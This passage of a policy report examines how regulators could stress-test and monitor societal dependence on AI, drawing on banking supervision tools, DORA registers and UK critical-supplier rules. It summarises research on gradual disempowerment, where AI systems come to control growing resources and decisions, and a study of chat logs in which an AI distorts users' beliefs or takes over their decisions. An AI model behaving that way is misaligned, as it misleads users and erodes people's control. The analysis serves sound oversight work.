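The answer includes every acceptable combination, and the agency can choose the cheapest. The last row is a hard limit, so no amount of backup from the rival model can make up for having too few people. Nagaraj and Lee describe the difference between this limit and a fine as "not for sale" versus "very expensive", because an agency could decide that breaking the rule was worth the fine.

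Their own illustrative simulation has a similar hard limit. It varied two safeguards, human review and the ability to undo actions, and below a certain amount of review no combination was acceptable, however much could be undone. Of all the combinations they tried, 53% were acceptable, and this fell to 38% against a stronger attacker.

The result also depended on how they measured a bad outcome. At first they required that no more than 1% of sessions lose over $2,500. When they instead required the *average* loss in the worst 1% of sessions to stay below $2,500, no combination of the two safeguards was acceptable, and they had to add a third that made the catastrophic action impossible. The limit on the average was harder to meet because the average included rare, irreversible transfers of about $80,000.

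Even a hard limit can be much weaker than it sounds. Nagaraj and Lee point out that a limit of one irreversible catastrophe per 1,000 sessions would allow 1,000 catastrophes in a system that runs a million sessions a year.

The sets can rank some agents. If one agent does more harm than another in every respect, any safeguards that are enough for it are also enough for the other. But if one leaks more data and the other loses more money, each may need safeguards that the other doesn't, and then the sets don't show which is worse.

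### When every service works

All these methods need a measurable harm, but people could lose influence while every service works well. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) calls one version of this "relative disempowerment". People keep their wealth, perhaps because they own capital or receive a basic income, while AI systems control a growing share of resources and make more of the economic decisions. Output grows quickly and living standards needn't fall. A stress test that measured only outages, injuries or lost income would record a pass every year.

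In a harsher version, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities. Ordinary measures would detect that, but perhaps only after people had lost the power to change it.

The British government has already found slow risks hard to score. Its guide to the 2026 register classes the evolving impact of AI as a chronic risk, one that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life. Chronic risks get no score from 1 to 5. The government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* says that probability-based estimates are less effective for these risks. It instead describes 26 of them, explores possible futures in workshops, and maps how the risks could interact. This can help officials plan, but it doesn't give them a threshold for acting.

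Adding up harm to individuals can also miss harm to institutions. Hacker and colleagues' criteria for systemic risk include irreversibility and collective harm that exceeds the sum of individual harms. If no claimant can appeal, each may lose some money, but the agency may also never learn that one of its rules is wrong, and the courts may never hear a case that would change it.

### Scoring what people can still change

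A test could instead measure whether people can take back a task they delegated, contest a decision, or replace an AI system. This would treat reversibility as an outcome, so an agency could fail the test before anything went wrong. No regulator has agreed on such a score, but the benefits agency example shows how one might work.

| | Today | Year 5 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims decided on time | 99% | 99% | 99% |
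| Wrong decisions | 3% | 2% | 2% |
| Time for people to take back all the work | 0 | 1 year | 3 years |
| Wrongful refusals corrected on appeal | 18% | 9% | 3% |
| Time to replace the AI system with another | 6 months | 3 months | 1 month |

The agency needs 250 trained staff to decide every claim by hand. It has that many today but would have 125 in year 5 and 32 in year 10, and each can train one newcomer a year. A supervisor could check the estimate by having staff decide one region's claims by hand for a month. Records of how often people use chatbots couldn't replace this check, because people can use a chatbot often without depending on it.

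The appeals figure combines how many people appeal with how often they win. Of every 1,000 people wrongly refused today, 300 appeal and human reviewers overturn 180 of the refusals, so 18% of the wrongful refusals are corrected. By year 10 just as many people appeal, but an AI system decides most of the cases and repeats most of the original mistakes, so only 30 people win. The supervisor could measure how well reviewers catch mistakes by giving them a mix of correct and incorrect decisions without saying which is which.

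By the usual measures, the agency is slightly better in year 10 than today. It can also replace its AI system faster, but only with another AI system. If the supervisor averaged the last three rows, the faster replacement could hide the loss of human control, so each row needs its own limit. If the agency had to be able to take back the work within one year and correct at least 15% of wrongful refusals on appeal, it would fail in year 5 because it corrected too few refusals.

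A company may be able to reverse a delegation to AI but be unwilling to do so. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that keep strict human oversight to lose out to rivals that give AI more control. A company might be able to take back its investment decisions within a week but go bankrupt if it did so alone. A useful score would therefore include how much the company would lose by reversing the delegation, both if it acted alone and if all its competitors did the same.

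Not every delegation is worth reversing, so someone has to decide which tasks matter enough to protect. That choice could affect the result more than any measurement.

### Who chooses the weights?

Critics could object that such scores present political choices as technical ones. Hacker and colleagues describe similar complaints about European law. Griffin, for example, argues that turning broad, value-laden ideas of risk into specific measures involves power struggles between regulators, companies, civil society and experts. Others worry that the rules give an appearance of control without settling which risks count.

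Supporters can reply that money values contain political choices too. A government that prices a lost hour by what people earn, rather than using the same price for everybody, values a cleaner's time below a lawyer's. Separate limits also imply prices. In a simplified version of Nagaraj and Lee's model, loosening the limit on data exposure by one unit would save about 0.48 units of spending on safeguards. A committee that refused to loosen it would be accepting that extra spending, even if it never discussed the price.

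The reply shows that no method is neutral, but some methods make the choices easier to see. Supervisors could publish the separate results before combining them, along with the weight at which the ranking would flip. In the example of the two failures, an elected parliament could then debate whether a decision without appeal is worse than 59 hours without a service. Nagaraj and Lee suggest a similar division of labour within a company. Specialist departments set the limits for their own kinds of harm, a senior committee decides on trade-offs between those harms, and the board, its lawyers or a regulator sets the limits that nobody may trade away.

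Agreeing on weights wouldn't end every dispute. Hacker and colleagues also cite Loi, Fabbri and Ferrario, who argue that different disciplines can legitimately model the same systemic risk in incompatible ways. A lawyer might count an appeal as available if the claimant has a right to one, while a sociologist might count it only if people like her use that right and sometimes win. In the benefits agency's tenth year, the lawyer would count an appeal as available to everyone and the sociologist to hardly anyone.

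## Which indicators could give early warning?

An early-warning indicator is a statistic that supervisors watch because it tends to rise or fall well before a crisis. The best-known indicator for banking crises compares a country's debt with its past trend. Even a good indicator of a rare event can raise several false alarms for each true one. Possible indicators of AI dependence include how many essential services have a tested fallback and how many beginners employers still hire. Nobody knows yet what level of either would be dangerous, because no society has been through a crisis of AI dependence.

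### The credit-to-GDP gap

Debt can grow for good reasons, such as a poor country acquiring its first mortgage market, so supervisors look for debt that has grown unusually fast. They calculate the credit-to-GDP gap, which is the ratio of household and business debt to the country's annual output (GDP), minus the long-term trend of that ratio. If debts come to 160% of GDP and the trend is 154%, the gap is 6 percentage points.

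Statisticians find the trend with a formula called the Hodrick-Prescott filter. If $y_t$ is the ratio in quarter $t$, the trend is the line $\tau_t$ that minimises

$$\sum_t (y_t-\tau_t)^2 + \lambda \sum_t \left[(\tau_{t+1}-\tau_t)-(\tau_t-\tau_{t-1})\right]^2$$

The first sum is small if the line stays close to the data, and the second is small if the line hardly bends. The international bank rules set the weight $\lambda$ at 400,000, far above the 1,600 that economists normally use for business cycles, so the trend changes direction very slowly. Each quarter's trend uses only the data up to that quarter, because a supervisor in 2006 couldn't have known the figures for 2008.

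Basel III uses the gap as a guide for setting the countercyclical buffer, as Drehmann and Tsatsaronis (2014), in *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers*, explain. This buffer is extra capital that banks build up in a boom and can use in a bust. The guide is zero for gaps of up to 2 points and reaches its maximum, 2.5% of risk-weighted assets, at 10 points. In between,

$$\text{buffer} = 2.5\% \times \frac{\text{gap} - 2}{8}$$

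A gap of 6 points gives a buffer of 1.25%. A bank with £50 billion of risk-weighted assets, like the one in the earlier example, would need another £625 million of capital.

*Anchoring countercyclical capital buffers* (Drehmann, Borio and Tsatsaronis, 2011) compared several indicators and found that the gap was the best guide to when banks should build the buffer up. It was less useful for deciding when to release the buffer. For that, Drehmann and colleagues preferred measures such as credit spreads, the extra interest that riskier borrowers pay, because these react as soon as banks get into trouble. *Early warning indicators of banking crises* (Aldasoro, Borio and Drehmann, 2018) found that household debt and cross-border debt were about as informative as total credit in more recent data.

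Critics have found several faults in the gap. It can rise in a recession, when banks are least able to hold more capital. If GDP falls by 5% and debts stay the same, a ratio of 160% becomes 168%. *Credit where credit is due*, from SEACEN, a research centre for Asian central banks, shows that the trend also relies heavily on the distant past, and cites simulations in which a sudden change in a country's borrowing took 20 years to disappear from the trend. The elaborate formula may also add little. *Mind the Basel Gap* (Lof and Jylhä, 2019) found that the gap is nearly equivalent to the change in the ratio over the past four years.

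Economists at the Bank for International Settlements accept that the filter can create "spurious dynamics", but the fixes they tested also had problems, according to Central Banking's *BIS economists test fixes for credit-to-GDP gap*. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis concede that many of the criticisms are accurate, but reply that the credit-to-GDP gap is meant as a common reference point for decisions, so it doesn't have to be right every time.

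### Hits, false alarms and AUROC

Economists judge an indicator against past crises by checking when it would have raised an alarm. An alarm shortly before a crisis is a hit, and any other is a false alarm. Suppose a country's records contain three years that came just before a crisis, with gaps of 12, 9 and 3 points, and five calm years, with gaps of 10, 4, 1, −2 and −6.

| Alarm sounds if the gap is above | Hits | False alarms |
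|---|---|---|
| 11 points | 1 of 3 | 0 of 5 |
| 8 points | 2 of 3 | 1 of 5 |
| 2 points | 3 of 3 | 2 of 5 |

A lower threshold catches more crises but raises more false alarms. To compare indicators without choosing a threshold, economists plot the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold and measure the area under the curve, called the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen pre-crisis year has a higher gap than a randomly chosen calm year. Here the pre-crisis year has the higher gap in 12 of the 15 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.8. An indicator no better than chance would score 0.5, and a perfect one would score 1.

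A high score doesn't guarantee a useful warning. Banks normally get up to a year to meet a higher buffer, so an alarm three months before a crisis could come too late.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose 5% of years precede a crisis, and an indicator sounds an alarm in 80% of those years and in 20% of all the others. Over 1,000 years of records from many countries, the results would be:

| | Crisis follows | No crisis follows | Total |
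|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 40 | 190 | 230 |
| No alarm | 10 | 760 | 770 |

Only 40 of the 230 alarms, or about 17%, are right. The indicator is decent, but calm years are so common that the fifth of them with false alarms far outnumber the years before a crisis. If crises followed only 1% of years, about 4% of the alarms would be right.

The alarm is still informative. The chance of a crisis is 5% overall, but 17% after an alarm and 1.3% without one. Taking a precaution at every alarm is worthwhile if it saves at least six times its cost when a crisis does come. A modest increase in capital might meet that test, but a ban on new mortgages probably wouldn't.

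### Looking for disempowerment in conversations

Researchers have begun to measure something close to lost human influence. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examines 1.5 million consumer conversations on Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of its four authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the other two co-wrote the original paper on gradual disempowerment.

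The researchers looked for three ways in which a conversation could disempower someone. The AI might distort the user's view of reality, for instance by confirming a delusion. It might make moral judgements for the user, such as declaring a partner "toxic". Or it might take over personal decisions and actions, such as writing a break-up message that the user sends word for word. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations and another rated the rest on a four-step scale from none to severe. They mostly measured the potential for harm, because a transcript seldom shows what the person did next.

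Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, distorted reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 76,000 a day for a service with 100 million daily conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health, and less than 1% of those about software. In 0.048% of all conversations, the researchers found signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief. They consider such figures a lower bound, since people who are misled may never realise it or may not come back to complain.

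Small rates like these are sensitive to mistakes by the AI that rates the conversations. Its ratings were within one step of a human's more than 95% of the time, which is a loose standard on a four-step scale. If it wrongly marked one in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, those errors alone would produce a severe rate of about 0.05%. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise.

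The researchers looked for a trend by rating more than 500,000 conversations on which users had left feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose, with a sharp increase around June 2025. A shift towards riskier subjects can't fully explain this, because the share also rose within those subjects. But different people may have been leaving feedback, or users may have become more willing to discuss their troubles. The researchers could not identify a single cause.

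Users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with disempowerment potential than to conversations in general. A supervisor who relied on customer satisfaction might therefore see it improve as the problem grew.

The study covers one company's product and looks at each conversation separately, so it can't show whether someone grows more dependent over months. It also doesn't count lost skill as disempowerment unless the skill matters to seeing the world accurately or acting on one's values, so its figures might not include a benefits agency whose staff had forgotten how to decide claims.

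### How much work people hand over

AI companies also publish data on how people divide work with AI. In its June 2026 report on Claude usage, Anthropic (2026) counts a conversation as automated if the user hands over a task, such as a translation, with little or no further input. It counts a conversation as augmentation if the user works with the AI to learn something, check something or develop a piece of work.

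The share of Claude.ai conversations involving joint work fell and then partly recovered in 2025, so an alarm raised that August would have looked false by November. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) gives the share as 57% in January 2025. It fell to 47% in August, then rose to 52% in November, according to Anthropic, and to 53% in February 2026, according to PPC Land.

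A supervisor who tracked only chat conversations could see joint work rise while people delegated more overall, because work was also moving to other tools. Anthropic (2026) reported in March that coding tasks were shifting from chat to more automated tools. In Anthropic's June figures, the user and Claude go back and forth 13 times in the median chat that produces a blog post or article. When people produce one in Claude Code, the company's tool for longer tasks, the median session contains a single human request.

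OpenAI's figures show that an indicator's reading depends heavily on what a supervisor counts. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz et al., 2026) compares use of Codex, OpenAI's tool for delegating tasks to AI agents, with use of the company's chatbot, ChatGPT. The table covers the 28 days to 11 June 2026.

| | Users of either product who used Codex | Codex's share of the two products' output |
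|---|---|---|
| Individual accounts | Under 1% | 16.5% |
| Organisations' accounts | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI's own staff | Nearly all | 99.8% |

Among users in organisations, fewer than one in five had used Codex, but it produced most of the output. The tasks are also getting longer. In December 2025, 2.1% of individual Codex users sent at least one task that an AI model estimated would take an experienced person eight hours or more. By May 2026 the share was 25.6%.

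Delegation can spread too fast for an annual survey to track. In some of OpenAI's non-technical teams, such as legal and recruiting, Codex's share of output rose from close to zero in January 2026 to about 20% in early April, and then to about 75% within a month. Johnston and colleagues stress that OpenAI is not a typical workplace, because its staff know the tools well and face no limits on using them.

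Heavy delegation to AI can reflect skill rather than dependence. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. Each request from an expert led to about 12 actions by the AI, compared with five for a novice, and experts' sessions succeeded more often. In a separate survey of about 9,700 Claude users, those who delegated most were about as likely as others to say they were learning more with AI. Anthropic notes that people can lose skills while feeling that they are learning, so the survey doesn't rule out skill loss.

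### Four candidate indicators

A supervisor monitoring dependence on AI would need to know what people could still do without it, which usage data don't measure. The four indicators proposed below would complement Mehta's proposed Capability Surge Index, which tracks how fast the models improve.

| Proposed indicator | What it would show | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of essential services that have run without their usual AI in a drill in the past year | Whether people could cope with an outage now | A short drill may be much easier than a long outage |
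| Time needed to switch supplier, measured in a drill | How long a supplier's failure would disrupt its customers | It can improve while human skills disappear |
| Number of beginners hired into work that AI now does | Whether there will be experienced staff in ten years | Hiring also falls in recessions |
| Share of decisions that a person reviews, and share of those the person overturns | Whether people still exercise judgement | People also overturn fewer decisions when the AI improves |

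Entry-level hiring would probably give the earliest warning, because an employer can stop training beginners years before its experienced staff leave. There are already signs of a decline. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, reports few layoffs but less hiring. Wallstreetcn's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* (2026), an account of Anthropic's study of its own workforce, reports that juniors fell from 27% of the company's technical hires in early 2025 to 9% in 2026. But a company that tripled its hiring while the junior share fell this much would take on as many juniors as before. Supervisors should therefore track the number of beginners hired as well as their share, across a whole profession, since one employer can hire people whom another has trained.

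Human review is hard to sustain because AI agents produce more than people can read. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon et al., 2026) found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80% of the delays in the company's Claude sessions come from agents waiting for human input. Managers who want faster work therefore have a reason to let people approve more of the agents' output without reading it.

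A low rate of overturned decisions is hard to interpret on its own. Suppose staff at the benefits agency review 500 AI decisions a day. At first 15 of these are wrong and the staff overturn 12, or 2.4% of the decisions they review. Five years later only 10 are wrong and the staff overturn four, or 0.8%. The AI now makes fewer errors, but the reviewers catch only 40% of them instead of 80%. A supervisor who saw only the overturn rate couldn't tell these two changes apart, which is another reason to test reviewers on known errors.

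### Choosing a threshold without a past crisis

Economists could test the credit-to-GDP gap against dozens of past banking crises. There have been no such crises from AI dependence, so nobody can calculate a hit rate, a false-alarm rate or an AUROC for any of the four indicators. If a supervisor decided that 70% of essential services should have a tested fallback, they would be choosing that figure by judgement.

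Copying the gap's method wouldn't help much either. The trend needs many years of data, and AI companies' usage figures go back only to about the start of 2025. The method would also hide steady change, which matters most here. If the share of decisions made without human review rose by three percentage points every year, the trend would rise at the same pace and the gap would stay close to zero. To detect a slow loss of influence, supervisors would have to watch the level itself.

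Drills could give supervisors some evidence of whether an indicator works. Suppose 40 agencies each switch off their AI for a week and 10 exceed their impact tolerances. Supervisors could pair each of those 10 with each of the other 30, making 300 pairs, and check which agency in each pair had hired fewer beginners over the previous five years. If it was the agency that exceeded its tolerances in 240 pairs, the hiring indicator would have an AUROC of 0.8. This would test only whether the indicator predicts trouble in an outage. Drills can't test whether an indicator predicts citizens losing influence over their government, because no government can create that loss for a week as an exercise.

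Officials could be required to explain publicly how they respond to an indicator even if it has no proven threshold. The credit-to-GDP gap partly works this way today. European Union law requires national authorities to publish the gap, the capital buffer it implies, and their reasons for the buffer they choose, which can be different. Britain, which has similar rules, raised its buffer to 2% in July 2023, when the gap was far below zero and implied no buffer. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee had argued that the trend used to calculate the gap still reflected the borrowing boom before 2008.

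The British committee could depart from the guide with some confidence because it had decades of research on the gap's faults. Officials responsible for AI would have no such research, and a threshold they invented might look more scientific than it is. A service just above the threshold could treat that as proof of safety. If the threshold were too strict, officials might give the same explanation for departing from it every year, and people might stop reading it.

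These are good reasons not to attach automatic penalties to an untested threshold. They are weaker reasons not to require an explanation when the threshold is crossed, because a false alarm would then only take up some officials' time. The trigger could also be a trend instead of a level. For example, if the share of essential services with a tested fallback fell for two years in a row, a minister might have to tell parliament why and whether the government intends to reverse the decline. Parliament could ask for this without knowing what level is dangerous, and after the next long outage it could check whether the explanation had been right.

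## What data would supervisors have to collect?

Supervisors would need a record of which essential services use which AI models, for which tasks, and what could replace them. The closest existing record covers only financial firms in the European Union, and it lists suppliers but not models. Bank regulators had a similar gap in their data in 2008 and took about ten years to fill most of it.

### What regulators couldn't see in 2008

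When Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy in September 2008, it was party to about 900,000 derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or another company's debt. Most were private agreements between two firms, and no public body had a full list, so regulators couldn't work out who would lose money if Lehman didn't pay. Other firms recorded Lehman's nearly 3,000 legal entities under different names and codes, so a bank might have to match the names by hand to work out its own total exposure to Lehman.

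After the 2008 crisis, regulators filled the gaps in their data in stages. In 2009 the G20 leaders agreed that firms should report derivatives to central databases, and firms in the EU began doing so in 2014. From 2012, companies could get a legal entity identifier (LEI), a 20-character code that identifies them in every country. The euro area had no shared loan-by-loan record until September 2018, ten years after Lehman failed. If an AI register also took ten years, it would be ready in about 2036.

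### Loan-by-loan records

The American stress test uses data from three reports known as the FR Y-14, which the Federal Reserve's *Supporting Statement for the Capital Assessments and Stress Testing Reports* describes. Banking groups with at least $100 billion in assets must file them. In the annual report, they project their income, losses and capital under each scenario. The quarterly report covers their loans, securities and trading positions, and the monthly report covers individual mortgages and credit-card accounts.

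Banks also send property addresses, so that the Federal Reserve can tell when two loans are secured by the same house. Suppose a house worth $300,000 secures a first mortgage of $240,000 and a second loan of $60,000. The second loan looks very safe on its own, because the house is worth five times as much. But the first lender gets paid first, so if the price falls by a fifth, a forced sale would leave nothing for the second. An AI register would need a similar way to match records, to show when two software products depend on the same model.

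US law requires banks to give the Federal Reserve data for stress tests. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires the Fed to test large banks, and the older Bank Holding Company Act lets it demand reports on their finances and risks. In the euro area, a 2016 ECB regulation created AnaCredit, a database of loans to companies and other organisations. Banks must report each of these loans separately if the borrower owes them at least €25,000.

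Even with these powers, changing the forms is slow. In June 2024 the Federal Reserve proposed collecting more detail on banks' lending to other financial firms, such as private credit funds. According to the Federal Reserve's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), most of the changes take effect at the end of December 2026. Banks objected to the work some of the other proposals would require, and the Federal Reserve dropped several, including one to collect data on exploratory market shocks.

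### Europe's register of technology suppliers

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to EU financial firms since January 2025. Under it, each firm must keep a register of its contracts with technology suppliers, using templates in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2956* (2024). For each contract, the firm names the supplier, the type of service, the yearly cost and the business function it supports. If the firm considers that function critical or important, it must also record:

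- how much it relies on the service, on a four-step scale that ends with "full reliance", meaning that a failure would interrupt the function immediately and for a long time
- how hard it would be to replace the supplier or do the work itself
- whether it has an exit plan and has identified another supplier
- when it last audited the supplier.

A test of AI dependence would need much of this information. But the firm only has to report whether an exit plan exists, not whether anyone has tried it. None of the 19 types of service listed in the templates is AI, so a bank that uses a language model might file it under data analysis or cloud services without naming the model.

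Firms rank the companies in each supply chain by their distance from the firm. If a bank buys loan software from a vendor, the vendor has rank 1. The AI company whose model the vendor uses has rank 2, and the cloud company that runs the model has rank 3. A supervisor could use these ranks to find shared suppliers that the banks' contracts don't reveal. But firms generally have to list subcontractors only for critical or important functions, and they decide which functions those are. If the bank decided that its loan software wasn't critical or important, the AI company and the cloud company could be missing from the register.

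An older register of outsourcing contracts shows what supervisors can learn from such data. The ECB's *Outsourcing trends in the banking sector* (2025) reports, using figures for the end of 2023, that contracts had four subcontractors on average and that half of the spending went to only 30 outside suppliers. Banks said that 82% of their outsourced critical functions would be difficult or impossible to move to another supplier. Of these, 95% would also be difficult or impossible to bring back in-house, which means that about 78% of the outsourced critical functions would be difficult or impossible to move in either way. These are the banks' own judgements, and a bank that had never tried to switch could overestimate or underestimate the difficulty.

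### Broken links and missing codes

The first DORA collection had many errors. The European Banking Authority (EBA) tested the system with a mixture of real and invented data, and its *Observations from testing of RoI reporting to the ESAs* (2025) lists the most common faults. The first is a broken link between tables, such as a risk assessment for a contract that appeared nowhere in the list of contracts. When the EBA checked one type of European company code, 58,170 entries had an invalid format and only 2,717 matched a company. Some firms had entered an LEI in the wrong place. Errors like these could cause a computer to miss a supplier when adding up exposures, even if a person might still recognise it.

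*DORA Register of Information* (2025), by the bank lobby group AFME, says that national authorities used different file formats and checking rules, and that errors as small as a wrong capital letter caused trouble. Suppliers outside the EU also need an LEI, the code regulators introduced after Lehman's collapse, to appear correctly in the register, but no general rule obliges them to get one, and some still lacked one in 2025.

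The data were good enough for some purposes. European regulators used the registers to choose 19 critical suppliers in November 2025, according to Banco de España's *Supervision of critical ICT third-party providers*. The Central Bank of Ireland's *Reporting Registers of Information* said firms would get clearer error messages in the 2026 collection.

### One record for one AI system

A register of AI dependence could start with far fewer fields. The invented record below is for the benefits agency, and its last column shows which of the six stress test requirements each field helps meet.

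| Field | Entry | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Service | Benefit claims, 10,000 a day, with a backlog limit of 40,000 | Threshold |
| Task delegated | Deciding all claims | Record of exposures |
| Model and version | Model M, version 4.2 | Scenario |
| Supplier and its cloud | Company S, on cloud C | Model of how harm spreads |
| Who reviews the output | Five caseworkers, who decide 200 sampled claims a day without seeing the AI's answers | Threshold for quality |
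| Substitute | 50 trained staff for 2,000 claims a day, and rival model R, on cloud C, for 8,000 | Buffer |
| Last fallback test | March 2026, when staff decided 1,700 claims in a day | Buffer |
| Time to switch | Six days to move to model R | Buffer |

The sixth requirement, authority, has no field because it comes from whatever law makes the agency fill in the record.

The substitutes cover all 10,000 daily claims on paper, but the staff processed only 1,700 in the test. Without the AI, the backlog would grow by 8,300 claims a day and pass the limit on the fifth day, before model R was ready. Model R also runs on the same cloud as model M, so it could not replace model M if the cloud failed.

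Supervisors could learn more by combining records. If ten public services bought software from ten different vendors, the combined records might show that seven of the products ran on the same model. If one version of that model turned out to be faulty, a supervisor could quickly find everyone using it.

That search would work only if the records were up to date. Irish firms filing their DORA registers in 2026 had to report information as of 31 December 2025, and an AI supplier might replace its model several times before the next filing. Suppliers could report version changes to the register automatically, while users updated the other fields once a year.

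To estimate how harm spreads, supervisors would also need records of past failures. EU financial firms must report major technology incidents, but about 15% of those notified in 2025 had no final report by the cut-off date, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The cost figures were especially poor.

### What supervisors still couldn't see

The main sources available in 2026 each cover a different part of the problem.

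| Source | What it covers | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| DORA registers | EU financial firms' technology contracts | Names of AI models, results of fallback tests, all other sectors |
| Bank of England and FCA survey | AI use at British financial firms that responded | Firms that didn't respond, all other sectors |
| AI companies' usage reports | Tasks people do with one company's products | Which services rely on the product, and how they would cope without it |

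AI companies choose what to put in their usage reports and can stop publishing them. *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Stability* (Rodríguez Fernández, 2026) points out that bank regulators have little power to demand more, because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are outside their direct reach. It also notes that American regulators left generative AI and AI agents out of their revised guidance on managing models in April 2026, so the guidance won't prompt banks to keep track of these systems. Mehta proposes a standard report for AI developers, but concedes that neither of the US agencies he would put in charge can compel developers to file one. His report also wouldn't cover the services that depend on the developers' products.

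AI inside other software is especially easy to miss. A hospital's records system might gain an AI summary tool in a routine update, and the hospital would have no contract with the company that made the model. Supervisors could require vendors to tell customers which models their products use, much as some vendors already supply a "software bill of materials", a list of the components in a program. But a vendor that sends each request to whichever model is cheapest that day could only list the models it might use.

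Staff may also use AI tools that their employer hasn't approved. A caseworker who pastes claims into a personal chatbot leaves no trace in the agency's contracts, and has good reason to deny it if a manager asks. An anonymous survey could give a rough idea of how common this is. Unapproved use could also distort a fallback test. If the agency switched off its official AI and staff used chatbots on their phones, the agency would record a better result than staff could achieve without AI.

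Many important businesses have no supervisor that could demand a record. A payroll company might serve 500 hospitals but have no health or financial regulator. National statistics offices could fill part of this gap. British businesses, for example, must by law answer many official surveys. A random sample would show how many firms depend on AI, but it would probably miss the payroll company that all the hospitals rely on.

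### The cost of answering

The Federal Reserve estimates that the 35 firms filing FR Y-14 reports will spend 774,828 hours a year on them. That is about 22,000 hours per firm, or roughly 11 full-time employees, which a large bank can afford but a local hospital can't.

Financial regulators limit the reporting burden by exempting small firms or asking them for less data. The EBA says that small, simple banks already report only 49% of what the full European rules require. But size is a poor guide to a firm's importance in a network, so exempting small firms could remove the payroll company from the register.

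Regulators also tend to collect more than they need. The EBA has proposed cutting the data points in Europe's harmonised bank reporting by about half. It also counted 671 requests from national authorities in 2025, covering almost 980,000 data points. In October, the Federal Reserve (2025) proposed dropping supporting documents that averaged more than 10,000 pages per firm. An AI register limited to the eight fields above would take much less work to fill in. If each record took ten hours a year, a hospital with 40 AI systems would spend 400 hours, about a fifth of one person's working year. The fallback tests would take far more work, but hospitals would need them to avoid reporting guesses.

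### Secrets and weak points

Companies may not want rivals to know which tasks they have automated or what their suppliers have promised them. The Federal Reserve deals with this problem by publishing none of the data it receives through the FR Y-14, and exemptions in American freedom of information law can protect the data from release. The Federal Reserve can still share the data with other officials. In 2015, for example, it planned to give them to a research office in the Treasury that had promised confidentiality (Federal Reserve, 2015).

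Outsiders can't check the supervisors' work if the data is secret. Publishing totals would help, but even a total can reveal confidential figures. If a sector has only two AI suppliers, for example, each can subtract its own sales from the total and learn the other's.

Privacy is easier to protect because most of the record is about organisations. The agency can list its reviewers by job instead of by name, and keep claimants' files out of the register. AnaCredit avoids much of the problem by leaving out loans to private individuals, but this means it can't show how much households owe on their mortgages.

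The main danger of an AI register is that an attacker who obtained it would learn which model to target and which services had no working substitute. Confidentiality rules would not protect the register from theft. In April 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises many American banks, told Congress that intruders had gained access to staff emails containing highly sensitive information about banks' finances.

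Governments could split the register to limit the damage from a theft. A central body would hold the names of models and suppliers, with a code number for each service, while health, tax and financial authorities would separately hold the fallback results and the key to the codes. The central body could still count how many services shared a model. But an attacker might guess some of the identities, since few organisations decide 10,000 benefit claims a day. Whoever ran a full stress test would also have to recombine the two parts.

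## Which AI companies would be supervised as critical suppliers?

A critical third party is a supplier that financial regulators oversee because its failure could disrupt many financial firms at once. Britain named its first nine in 2026, including the cloud arms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but chose none of them for developing foundation models. The most popular model developers probably have enough financial customers to qualify, but it is less clear that losing one of their models would threaten the financial system. The British regime and its EU counterpart protect only finance, so they would not help a hospital or benefits agency that depended on the same model.

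### How Britain chooses

According to HM Treasury's *Critical third parties* (2022), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee concluded in 2021 that growing reliance on a few cloud companies could threaten financial stability unless regulators oversaw them directly. Parliament created the necessary powers in 2023 by amending the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*. The Treasury may designate a supplier only if it believes that a failure or disruption of the supplier's services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. It must consider how much those services matter to essential activities, and how many and what types of financial firms use them.

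The Treasury normally designates critical suppliers on the recommendation of the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA. The Bank of England's *The Regulators' approach to the oversight of critical third parties* (2024) explains that the regulators look first at how many firms use the supplier, then at how harm could spread, and then at other factors, such as whether rivals could take on its customers. HM Treasury's *Critical Third Parties Approach to Designation* (2024) allows about six months for each decision, including around three for the company to make its case.

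The first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026 and covered Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. The Treasury had found that more than 65% of UK organisations relied on these four for their infrastructure, according to *UK names Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle 'critical'* (Stanciuc, 2026). Wraight (2026) reported in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* that the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 on 17 November. These five supply products such as investment software, market data and payment systems. Some of the cloud companies also make foundation models or sell access to them, but the Treasury described the first four as the largest cloud providers to British finance.

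### What a designated supplier has to do

The rules apply mainly to the services whose failure could threaten the financial system, and not to the rest of the company. Under the Bank of England's *Operational resilience* (2024), a supplier must, among other things:

- map the people, technology and subcontractors behind each of these services
- set a maximum tolerable level of disruption for each one
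- test the services against severe but plausible scenarios, and rehearse its response to an incident
- report serious incidents to the regulators and the affected firms
- plan for the end of a service, including through its own insolvency.

"Disruption" includes a service that doesn't perform as intended, so a model that stayed online but gave bad answers could count. The regulators give the example of many firms relying on one supplier's AI model. If the model's performance drifted, the consequences could spread across the financial system.

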